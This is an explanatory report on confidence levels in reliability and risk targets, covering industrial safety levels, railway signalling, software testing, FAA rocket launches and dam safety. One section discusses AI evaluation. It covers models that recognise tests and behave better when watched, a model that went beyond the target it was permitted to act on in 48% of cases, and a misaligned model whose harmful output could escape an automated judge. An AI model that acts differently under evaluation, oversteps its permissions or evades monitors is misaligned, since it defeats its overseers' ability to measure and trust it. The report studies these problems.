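The effect is easiest to calculate in Bayesian terms with a flat prior, which makes percentiles of the failure rate equal to confidence limits. Suppose each device has its own record of 2 failures in 10 million hours. The sum of the 70% limits is then at about the 73rd percentile of the total failure rate for two devices, the 87th for ten and the 99th for fifty. This assumes the errors are independent. If one handbook understates all the rates by the same factor, adding more devices does not make the sum more conservative.

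Backups have the opposite effect. If a function fails only when two identical devices fail, its failure probability depends on the square of their shared failure rate. Squaring the 70% limit gives the 70th percentile of the squared rate, but squaring stretches the upper tail, which raises the mean. With no failures on record, the mean of the squared rate is 38% higher than the square of the 70% limit. With three identical devices, the mean of the cubed rate is 3.4 times the cube of the limit. An engineer who uses 70% limits for highly redundant systems can therefore calculate a failure probability below the mean.

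Failures that disable all the devices at once reduce this effect, because their probability rises only in proportion to the failure rate. Boiteau and colleagues assume that 10% of failures are of this kind.

The study compared the 70% method with full distributions on three systems. For a level sensor with one failure in 561,000 hours, the observed rate was 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the 70% upper confidence limit was 4.35 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The industrial system was a pressure shutdown with three sensors and two valves, and its valve data included 19 failures. The table shows how much each method raised the calculated probability of failure on demand above the value obtained by ignoring uncertainty.

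| System | 70% limit on each input | 90th percentile of the result | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two level sensors, both needed | +118% | +88% | SIL 2 to SIL 1 with both methods |
| Two level sensors, either sufficient | +154% | +123% | Stays at SIL 3 |
| Industrial pressure shutdown | +19% | +35% | Stays at SIL 2 |

Boiteau and colleagues conclude that the 70% method is more pessimistic than the distribution method when data are scarce, but less pessimistic when data are plentiful. The result for plentiful data makes sense because the 70% limit hardly differs from the observed rate when many failures have been recorded.

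The first half depends on how they fitted the distribution. They used a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 9.6 and set its mean to the observed rate, much like the aerospace practice that Britton and colleagues criticise. For one sensor, its 90th percentile is about 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just below the 70% limit. But the 5th and 95th percentiles they calculated from the sensor's record imply a higher median. A lognormal distribution through those two points has a 90th percentile of about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, above the 70% limit. Which method looks stricter therefore depends on whether the fit fixes the mean or those two percentiles.

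Simulating the distributions took several minutes, while the 70% method was almost instantaneous. Boiteau and colleagues suggest reserving simulation for systems close to the boundary between two levels.

### Why 70% seemed enough

Kenexis argues that the 70% limit is, and always has been, the margin of safety in these calculations, so further uncertainty analysis is "unnecessary and counter-productive". The rest of the method partly supports this view. The 61508 Association says that industrial databases tend to overstate the rate of random hardware failures because they often include failures with other causes. The rules on backups also limit the damage from a bad estimate. Lundteigen calls these rules "brake pads" for engineers who might otherwise trust their calculations too much. Optimistic failure rates can make a design with too few backups look adequate.

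There is also a statistical argument for 70%. In the earlier table, the 70% limit is always 5% to 22% above the Bayesian mean. For a single device, it is therefore only slightly more cautious than a rule based on the mean, and engineers can calculate it without choosing a prior.

A 70% confidence limit is a weak guarantee about any particular component. If a company calculates 70% limits for 100 types of device, up to 30 of the true failure rates may be above their limits. An engineer who wants better protection against a record that shows too few failures by chance needs to use a higher percentage, as IEC 61508 does elsewhere. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* describes 95% confidence figures for relying on a product's operating history.

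### Certified rates and rates in the field

The confidence level covers only chance variation in the number of devices that fail. It does not allow for a harsher environment, missing failure reports or a manufacturer's optimism. The 61508 Association says that stress at the installation site often makes failure rates vary by up to a factor of three either side of the norm. For a device with ten recorded failures, the 70% limit is only 25% above the estimated rate. Even with two recorded failures, a threefold increase would take the true rate above the 90% limit.

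Failure rates also vary between sources. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, reports differences of more than a factor of ten between databases. *Sources of Mistakes in PFD Calculations for Safety Related Loop Typicals* found large discrepancies between probabilities calculated from component data and those from a second method. Goble (2016) says in *Getting Good Failure Rate Data (IEC 61511:2016)* that the strong wording on data quality in IEC 61511 is a defence against the extremely low failure rates some manufacturers publish.

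This evidence suggests that the source of the data often matters more than whether the confidence limit is 70% or 90%. A manufacturer that counts only the failed devices customers send back may record many millions of hours with hardly any failures, and the chi-squared formula will then give a low limit on the failure rate at any confidence level. None of the evidence compares a certificate with the field record of the same device, so it does not show how optimistic certificates usually are.

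Lundteigen describes requirements for operators to record and classify failures, recalculate the probability of failure at regular intervals, and replace equipment or test it more often if it performs worse than required. These checks reduce the harm from a wrong initial failure rate, provided enough devices are in use to reveal the error.

The confidence level does not cover systematic failures, such as those caused by a mistake in a specification or in software. The draft third edition, IEC (2025), says that their probability cannot in general be quantified, but it allows engineers to treat a function's target failure rate as achieved if they have met all the standard's requirements. These include design and checking procedures that, like aviation's development assurance, become stricter at higher levels.

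Abrahamsen and Røed (2010) object in *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements* that a calculated probability can hide uncertainty in the knowledge it is based on. The Norwegian offshore regulator raises a similar objection.

### Railway signalling

European railways use the same four levels but start from hazards such as a signal that shows green when it should show red. EN 50126 is the European standard for managing railway reliability and safety, and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems. The main target is the tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a given hazard may occur.

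Engineers can calculate a tolerable hazard rate from the accident rate a railway will accept. Suppose a railway will tolerate 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour caused by false green signals in one control area, and one false green in ten would lead to a collision (both figures are invented). The tolerable hazard rate is then 10⁻⁸ false greens per hour. If either of two functions could cause the false signal, engineers might allocate half the rate to each, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. EN 50129 puts a function with that target in SIL 4, which covers rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, as in IEC 61508.

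European Union law sets fixed targets that can make this derivation unnecessary. The targets apply to failures of a technical system's functions and appear in the common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation 402/2013, as amended in 2015.

| What the failure could lead to directly | Design target per operating hour |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic accident, typically affecting many people and killing several | 10⁻⁹ or less |
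| A critical accident, typically affecting very few people and killing at least one | 10⁻⁷ or less |

If a company demonstrates that a function meets the relevant target, it does not have to reduce the associated risk further, whereas the British duty is to keep reducing risk even after it falls below a limit. The targets are also meant to help national authorities accept each other's assessments, so that a signalling system approved in one country does not have to be justified again in another.

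The regulation sets no confidence level for either target, and neither does the table in EN 50129 that links hazard rates to integrity levels. A company could compare the target with a calculation based on observed failure rates, 70% confidence limits, or handbook values that may or may not be conservative. Testing before a system enters service cannot show that it meets the 10⁻⁹ target, since even 10,000 units would have to run for almost 14 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate this at 70% confidence.

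Assessors deal with the missing confidence level largely by examining the design. For SIL 3 and SIL 4 signalling, EN 50129 requires that no single random hardware fault make the system unsafe. The system must also detect a first fault and go to a safe state, usually by turning signals red, before a second fault is likely. Many systems do this with two computers that constantly compare their results.

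This makes errors in the failure rate much less important. Suppose each computer gives a dangerous wrong output at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the comparison stops the system within one second. A hazard requires the other computer to fail in the same way during that second, so the hazard rate is about 2λ² × (1/3,600), or 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour. If λ were actually 100 times higher, the hazard rate would rise 10,000 times to 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which still meets the target of 10⁻⁹. Using a 70% or 90% confidence limit instead of the observed rate would not change the decision.

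As on aircraft, shared failures can dominate the hazard rate. If one in 10,000 of a computer's dangerous failures also produced the same wrong output in the other, those shared failures would occur at 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the entire target. If the share were one in 100, the hazard rate would be 100 times too high. Such small fractions are very hard to measure, so assessors have to look for shared causes such as a common power supply.

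The regulation also requires companies to control systematic failures through safety and quality processes that match the severity of the target. An independent body assesses how the company applied the risk assessment method and whether the results are sound. This body can question an optimistic failure rate or ask for a sensitivity test, but no European rule specifies how confident the company must be that its signalling system meets 10⁻⁹.

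## What a short record of tests or flights can show

Once a regulator states a confidence level, simple arithmetic gives the number of failure-free trials a claim needs. If a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, it survives n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system exactly at p would survive it only 1 − C of the time:

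(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The full formula also gives the 299 metal specimens in the aircraft rules. With no failures, it agrees with the chi-squared bound for components.

| Claim: failure probability below | Trials at 70% confidence | Trials at 95% | Trials at 99% |
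|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 120 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,204 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 1.2 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.2 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 70% to 99% requires less than four times as many failure-free trials, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower, at the same confidence, requires ten times as many. If each trial is an hour of operation, demonstrating the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence requires 3 billion hours without a failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years.

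Systems that are safer than the limit also often fail the test. A system whose true failure probability is half the limit has a 22% chance of completing the 95% test without a failure, and one whose probability is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. If a single failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this kind of arithmetic to flight-control software. Software does not wear out, but its failures look random because the inputs that trigger its faults arrive unpredictably. If a program may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, its mean time to failure must be 10¹⁰ hours. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

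Even with extrapolation from the progress of debugging, testing would take too long. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another proposed shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and take a majority vote on each output. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three executions in a trillion. But independence is very hard to demonstrate. If shared failures happened at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would probably reveal none. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which shared failures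 were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls, however, process ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an assessor with no other knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Showing a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours therefore requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation.

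A good record for the development method adds only limited confidence. If a method has met its reliability target on all ten previous projects, and the assessor started with no view of it, the probability that it will succeed on the next is 11/12. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and only another long failure-free run would give confidence that they haven't.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still held this view two decades later, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With more tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and the software that checks the answers is correct. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a universal limit on what anyone can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

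### Starting from a partial belief

Assessors usually know something about a program before they test it, for instance that its developers have mathematically checked parts of the code. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that such evidence may justify part of a prior distribution but not all of it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only that part. It takes the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

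Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults at all, and has no view on how unreliable it would be otherwise. The program then completes a test run without failing. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a single failure rate. If a is the probability of surviving one run at that rate, then:

probability of surviving a second run of the same length = (0.9 + 0.1a²) / (0.9 + 0.1a)

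This probability is lowest, at 97.4%, when a is about 0.49, because a program with a much smaller a would probably have failed already and one with a much larger a would probably survive again. The assessor can therefore claim at least 97.4%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who has no prior knowledge. If the initial belief is 50% instead of 90%, the minimum is 83%.

The gain from testing is limited to a future period about as long as the test. For a much longer period, the guaranteed figure falls back to 90%, the initial belief before testing.

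*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much testing the method can require when the initial belief is weak. To claim a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands. An assessor who takes only three probabilities from that prior and assumes the worst about the rest needs 46,861.

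If the assessor has stated only a belief that the software is perfect, a single failure refutes it. The worst remaining possibility is then software that almost always fails, so the guaranteed probability of success drops to zero, however many demands the software has handled correctly. To avoid this, the assessor must also justify a probability that the software is imperfect but very reliable. For the 46-demand claim, "very reliable" has to mean a failure probability of no more than about 2 in 10,000. With a looser definition, no number of later successes can restore the claim.

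Conservative Bayesian inference also assumes that trials are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a large effect. They accept that for ultra-high reliability the conclusion depends strongly on the prior. The method is therefore most useful for modest claims, or where there is strong evidence, such as a proof, that a simple program has no faults.

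### The first flights of a new rocket

The FAA also licenses commercial launches, for which it has to estimate failure probabilities from much shorter records. It needs these probabilities to calculate the risk that debris from a failed rocket will hurt people on the ground. In 2000 it proposed assuming a 31% chance of failure for each of a rocket's first 15 flights and 10% for each of the next 15. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) replaced that proposal with a method based on flight records.

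For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the guide uses the record of other rockets developed and launched in similar circumstances. From 1980 to 2002, developers who had never launched successfully before failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 with new rockets. The guide estimates the probability of failure as the upper end of a two-sided 60% confidence interval, which leaves 20% on each side. That gives about 86% for the inexperienced developers and 40% for the experienced ones, compared with observed failure rates of 73% and 28%.

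After two flights, the guide switches to the rocket's own record and to the midpoint of the interval. The table shows the estimate for the next flight, with the interval in brackets.

| Flights completed | No failures so far | One failure so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% (0–55%) | 50% (11–89%) |
| 3 | 21% (0–42%) | 39% (7–71%) |
| 5 | 14% (0–28%) | 27% (4–49%) |
| 8 | 9% (0–18%) | 18% (3–33%) |
| 10 | 7% (0–15%) | 15% (2–27%) |

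The midpoint of the confidence interval is close to a mean estimate of the failure probability. After eight successes and no failures, the midpoint is 9%, and a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior, which the FAA also accepts, is 10%. A 95% upper confidence limit would be 31%. The FAA may adjust the estimate, for example after a company fixes the cause of a failure, but the adjusted estimate must stay within the interval.

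A new developer's estimated probability of failure can fall from 86% to 28% after two successful flights, partly because the FAA then stops using an upper limit and stops counting other companies' failures.

The FAA has since drafted guidance that would smooth this out, and invited comments on it in *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025). The draft, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, drops the preference for the binomial table because the table leaves out what is already known about similar rockets and their operators. The draft suggests a Bayesian update that starts from the record of similar vehicles and adds the rocket's own flights.

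Choosing the similar vehicles is the hard part. Operators have to compare designs, how thoroughly each vehicle was tested before launch and how mature each company's safety organisation is. In the draft's example, new operators had 19 failures in 67 early flights. The FAA split these flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. One group had 10 failures in 14 flights, and the other two had 4 in 27 and 5 in 26.

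The draft tests whether such a division is justified by giving each group a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain probability. Its parameters are the group's number of failures plus 0.5 and its number of successes plus 0.5. The first group's curve hardly overlaps with the others, so it counts as distinct. The other two curves overlap too much to separate. The operator has to set the threshold for this test.

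If a company in the first group used that group's curve as its prior at full weight, its estimated failure probability would be 70% before the first flight, 62% after two successes and 46% after eight. The 2005 table gives 9% after eight successes. Operators can reduce this gap by giving less weight to less similar rockets, and can exclude the other rockets from the estimate once their own record is demonstrably different.

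The draft also includes a check on the method. The operator should reconsider the method if a rocket with a predicted failure probability of P fails fewer than 1/(1.5P) flights after the previous failure. At a predicted 5%, two failures within 13 flights would trigger a review.

### When tests differ from use

A failure-free record supports an upper limit on the chance of failure only for the conditions in which the trials took place. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs the software will meet in operation. The Shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger support a 95% upper confidence limit of about 12% on the chance of losing a vehicle, only for launches in similar weather. The FAA's 2005 guide cites the link between temperature and O-ring leaks as a reason to adjust an estimate.

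Even a small gap in what the trials cover can account for most of the upper limit on a system's failure rate. Suppose a system passes 3,000 trials, but one real use in a hundred is of a kind the trials never include. The system might fail on all of those uses, so the overall limit is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

Trials of AI models have a further problem, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate will be lower in tests than in use. Running more tests will then give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, but will not show the rate in use.

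For example, if a model recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, only 300 of 3,000 tests without misbehaviour are evidence about ordinary use. The 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use then rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, the record gives no limit. Testers cannot simply discard the recognised tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

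OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model was released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to act on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. The upper limit this result places on the true failure rate depends on the number of cases tested. At 95% confidence, no failures in 50 cases gives an upper limit of 5.8%, and none in 1,000 gives 0.3%.

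Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh failure-free results alongside the remaining failures, the evidence that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

### Estimating rare AI failures from small samples

Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

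Sampling on that scale is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated probability of harm = average of (probability under original model / probability under unsafe version) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

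If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a failure at that rate. The method's results generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, using 10 to 20 times fewer.

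The same experiments show that risk estimates can depend heavily on the choice of inputs, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

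Angell and colleagues predict the worst case among new requests by estimating F, the share of requests whose probability of harm is below some level. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. They used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to make reliable predictions about the other 70%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates further, to many more requests than the test set contains. It fits a straight line to the most dangerous requests in the test set, relating a score based on the probability of harm to the logarithm of the number of requests. It then extends the line to forecast, for example, how dangerous the worst request in a million would be. Statistical theory supports such a line under fairly general conditions, but the test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating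 from debugging also applies, since a trend that fits the observed range may not continue beyond it.

Both methods still need representative trials. Angell and colleagues split their requests into two parts at random, so both parts came from the same population and could contain rewordings of the same request. Real users may ask for things that neither part contains. Their method also needs access to the model's weights and an automated judge that recognises harm. They note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge does not detect. They tested single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying, so their results do not show how well the method works for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

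## The whole distribution on the chart: dam safety

Engineers can't repeatedly test a dam to failure, and they have little record to count from because each dam stands on its own foundation and few recent American dam failures have killed anyone. They therefore estimate many of the probabilities by judgement, and the estimates have wide ranges. They plot these estimates on a chart next to a guideline, usually showing the range as well as the central figure.

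### The limits

Three US federal bodies use such charts. The Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 hazardous dams and dikes in the western states. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) has its own dams and levees. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydroelectric projects and judges the analyses that dam owners submit. Their limits appear in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), USACE's *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) and FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines Chapter 3 Risk Assessment* (2016). USACE has since replaced its bulletin, and FERC's *About Risk-Informed Decision Making (RIDM)* still lists the commission's guidelines as interim.

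| Body | Yearly probability of failure | Yearly risk to the most exposed person | Expected deaths per year | Failures that could kill 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation | 10⁻⁴ | No separate limit | 10⁻³ | Limit on failure probability stays at 10⁻⁶ |
| USACE | No separate limit | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³, if its line matches Reclamation's | Close scrutiny if the probability is 10⁻⁶ or less |
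| FERC | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | Full review of benefits and risks if the probability is below 10⁻⁶ |

The figure for USACE's expected deaths relies on Reclamation's statement that it uses the same basic thresholds as the other federal agencies.

The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), a voluntary association, influenced all three. ANCOLD says its current guidelines have essentially the same framework as its 2003 edition. FERC's adaptation of that edition uses an individual limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, the same as HSE's limit for the public. ANCOLD also limits societal risk with a curve of frequency against deaths. Nielsen and Buckman argue in an Australian conference poster for a stricter individual limit of 1 in 100,000.

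Reclamation justifies its 10⁻⁴ limit by comparing it with the average American's chance of dying in a given year, which is about 0.9%, or 90 times higher. The limit applies to the dam's chance of failing, so it is stricter than the same limit on a person's risk. Suppose a dam has a 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ chance of failing each year, and the most exposed resident is at home 60% of the time and has a 50% chance of dying if the dam fails while they are there. That resident's annual risk is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the individual limit, but the dam exceeds the limit on failure.

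For expected deaths, analysts multiply the probability of each type of failure by the deaths it would cause, and add the results. FERC also plots the yearly frequency of failures that kill N or more people, with a limit line at 10⁻³/N. Suppose a dam has an 8 × 10⁻⁵ yearly chance of a failure that kills 10 people and a 9 × 10⁻⁶ yearly chance of one that kills 100. The frequencies of 10 or more deaths and of 100 or more deaths are both just under the line, but the expected loss is 1.7 × 10⁻³ deaths per year, which is over the limit on expected deaths. A dam that meets the limit on expected deaths always meets the line limit too, because N times the frequency of N or more deaths is never greater than the expected number of deaths.

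Reclamation relaxes the limit on expected deaths for the largest disasters. If a failure would kill 10,000 people, a limit of 10⁻³ expected deaths would require a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. Reclamation accepts 10⁻⁶ because it would rather spend its money on dams that are more likely to fail.

### From a story to a probability

An analysis starts with a written account of how a particular dam could fail. In a Bureau of Reclamation example, water seeps through fractured granite beneath an earth dam. When the reservoir reaches a critical level, the flow begins to wash soil from the base of the dam into the fractures, a process engineers call internal erosion. No filter catches the soil, and the material above the growing hole is too stiff to collapse into it. The hole reaches the reservoir, attempts to stop the leak fail, and the crest gives way.

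The team breaks the story into steps, estimates the probability of each one given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies:

P(failure) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all earlier steps)

Specialists estimate the probabilities of floods and earthquakes beforehand, using published procedures. For most other steps, the engineers begin with a probability of 0.5 or with a frequency from past incidents. They then list what makes the step more or less likely at this dam and adjust the number. A facilitator checks that the estimates fit the evidence and can stop the analysis if they do not. Reclamation advises aligning the mean of each distribution with the majority of the individual estimates and generally not giving outliers equal weight, so the final range can be narrower than the range of individual estimates.

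The table applies the method to a similar dam, with invented figures. Each range is lognormal, and the errors are independent.

| Step | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reservoir reaches the critical level in a given year | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Erosion starts at the base of the dam | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The flow carries soil away without a filter stopping it | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
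| The hole stays open and reaches the reservoir | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nobody stops the leak, and the dam breaches | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Failure of the dam, per year | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The mean failure probability is 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If the failure would kill 20 people, the limit of 10⁻³ expected deaths per year allows a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The median meets that limit, but the mean exceeds it by about a quarter. In a simulation, 32% of the results would exceed the limit.

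### What the agencies compare with the line

The Bureau of Reclamation plots a "best estimate" of failure probability and of expected deaths. The best estimate is probably close to a mean, because the bureau aligns the means of the inputs with the team's estimates and defines total expected deaths as an expected value. When it repairs a dam, it generally aims to reduce the mean estimated risk to a tenth of the guideline or less, which leaves room for later studies to raise the estimate.

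FERC does not formally choose a statistic, but its measure of expected deaths is an average. It warns that if the mean and median are far apart, the high end of the range may largely determine the mean. USACE's bulletin does not name a statistic either. In the Australian Water School's *QA RMC TotalRisk*, Haden Smith, the lead engineer of USACE's risk software, calls the mean "the decision theoretic best estimate".

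That software, RMC-TotalRisk, repeats the calculation 1,000 times by default and can repeat it up to 10,000 times, according to USACE's *Risk Analyses*. Each repetition gives a curve of the probability of exceeding a given loss. The example chart in USACE's *Risk Analysis Results* shades the middle 90% of the results in red, with the mean and median curves on top and the limit as a dotted black line. Users can replace the Corps's limit with ANCOLD's 2022 limit.

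Reclamation's chart has a single marker for the whole dam, with a vertical band for the uncertainty in failure probability and a diagonal one for the uncertainty in expected deaths. Its template used to calculate these bands by adding up the lower and upper bounds for each type of failure. Reclamation abandoned this method in 2022, partly because adding percentiles does not generally give the same percentile of the total. Users had also come to treat the bands as objective and hesitated to change them, even when the bands did not match what the team knew. The team now chooses the bands itself, so the share of a band above the line also depends on the team's judgement.

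None of the three agencies says what share of the distribution above the line should prompt action. When a range straddles the guideline, FERC considers whether the part above it is "significant enough to warrant further action or studies". It says that uncertainty "is not used explicitly" in comparing risks with the guidelines, though it matters for setting priorities. USACE considers uncertainty especially when an estimate is on or near a line. In the example, the 32% above the line would be a reason to look further, but not enough to determine whether to act.

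The Bureau of Reclamation suggests using an upper percentile for temporary risks during construction, such as the risk of a flood while workers have lowered part of the crest. It says planning for the 99th percentile estimate of the 100-year flood may sometimes be better than planning for the mean estimate of the 1,000-year flood. The bureau can choose when and how to build, so a low best estimate is a weaker reason to accept the risk.

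### When low confidence means more investigation

Reclamation also rates its confidence in the result, from low to high. It defines confidence as the likelihood that new information would leave the best estimate on the same side of the guideline, or otherwise supporting the same decision. Confidence can therefore be high even when the range is wide. If a dam's failure probability is somewhere between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻³ and the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁵, engineers can be confident that the dam needs work even though the range spans a factor of ten.

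If confidence is low, Reclamation first tries to raise it, for example by drilling or updating the flood estimates. If confidence and estimated risk are both high, it focuses on reducing the risk. Under Norway's offshore industry rule, by contrast, a criterion counts as unmet when knowledge is weak.

Reclamation's approach amounts to a value-of-information rule, under which an investigation is worth paying for if it could change the decision and if waiting for the result would cause a smaller loss than a wrong decision. Suppose most of the doubt about the example dam comes from whether the fractures beneath it are open, and the team thinks there is a 30% chance that they are. The yearly failure probability would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ with open fractures and 1 × 10⁻⁵ with closed ones, which gives a mean of 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. A new filter would cost $20 million, and boreholes that settle the question would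 cost $1 million and take two years.

| | Build the filter now | Drill first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the fractures are open | $20 million | $21 million |
| Cost if the fractures are closed | $20 million | $1 million |
| Average cost | $20 million | $7 million |
| Expected deaths during a two-year delay | None | 0.0024 |

Drilling first saves $13 million on average. The expected deaths during the delay are equivalent to about $22,000 at $9.2 million per life, a US Department of Transportation value that FERC cites. If the fractures are closed, the dam needs no filter, because its failure probability is then a fifth of the limit.

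The calculation assumes that the agency must build the filter if the fractures are open. Over 50 years, the filter would prevent at most 0.18 expected deaths, at a cost of $111 million per life. FERC wants risks reduced to the line regardless of cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. Under ANCOLD's 2003 guidance, as FERC adapts it, the justification for the same spending just below the line would be poor, because the cost per life is more than ten times the value of a life.

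A dam just below the line can also be worth investigating. If the team puts the chance of open fractures at 20%, the mean falls to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the dam passes. An agency that looked only at the mean would investigate no further, even though drilling would have a 1 in 5 chance of showing that the dam's risk is 3.6 times the limit.

Investigating first is a mistake if the danger is urgent. If muddy water is already leaking from the dam and the yearly chance of failure is 1%, 0.4 deaths are expected downstream during a two-year study. The Bureau of Reclamation would consider interim measures, such as keeping the reservoir lower. Studies may also fail to settle the question, and FERC asks decision-makers to recognise when more work is unlikely to reduce the uncertainty much.

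Low confidence can also delay repairs to a dangerous dam. On Reclamation's five-level priority scale, a dam with a relatively high estimated risk but low confidence typically gets the second-lowest priority, while the top two levels typically involve high confidence. If the fractures are open, a well-studied dam with a lower risk could be repaired first. A percentile rule would instead raise such a dam's priority, because a wider range makes a dam look worse.

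### Judgement and missed mechanisms

Critics object that the numbers rely too much on engineers' opinions. The Bureau of Reclamation notes that the forensic team that investigated the 2017 spillway incident at Oroville Dam in California called engineering judgement "inherently fallible". It also cites an argument that cognitive biases can skew experts' estimates. The bureau replies that its engineers judge simple physical events at a particular dam. It adds that an error of a factor of two or three should have little practical effect, because the numbers are only part of the case for action.

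That reply is reasonable for ranking dams that differ by factors of 100. It is weaker near the line, where halving the mean in the example would turn a fail into a pass. Errors can also multiply, so a team that is too optimistic by a factor of two at each of the five steps gets a result 32 times too low. The agencies protect against such errors mainly by not basing decisions on the estimate alone. FERC describes risk estimates as "little more than index values" and does not want anyone to declare a dam safe or unsafe based on one. Engineers must also write a "dam safety case", an argument that reconciles the estimate with the dam's design, condition and performance.

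Fell and Rodd, who have reviewed assessments of large concrete dams in Australia, report that risk analysis sometimes does not fit ANCOLD's conventional design criteria. They attribute this partly to risk analysts relying on numerical models of three-dimensional effects and on load sharing between neighbouring blocks of the dam. Such assumptions can change the estimated risk.

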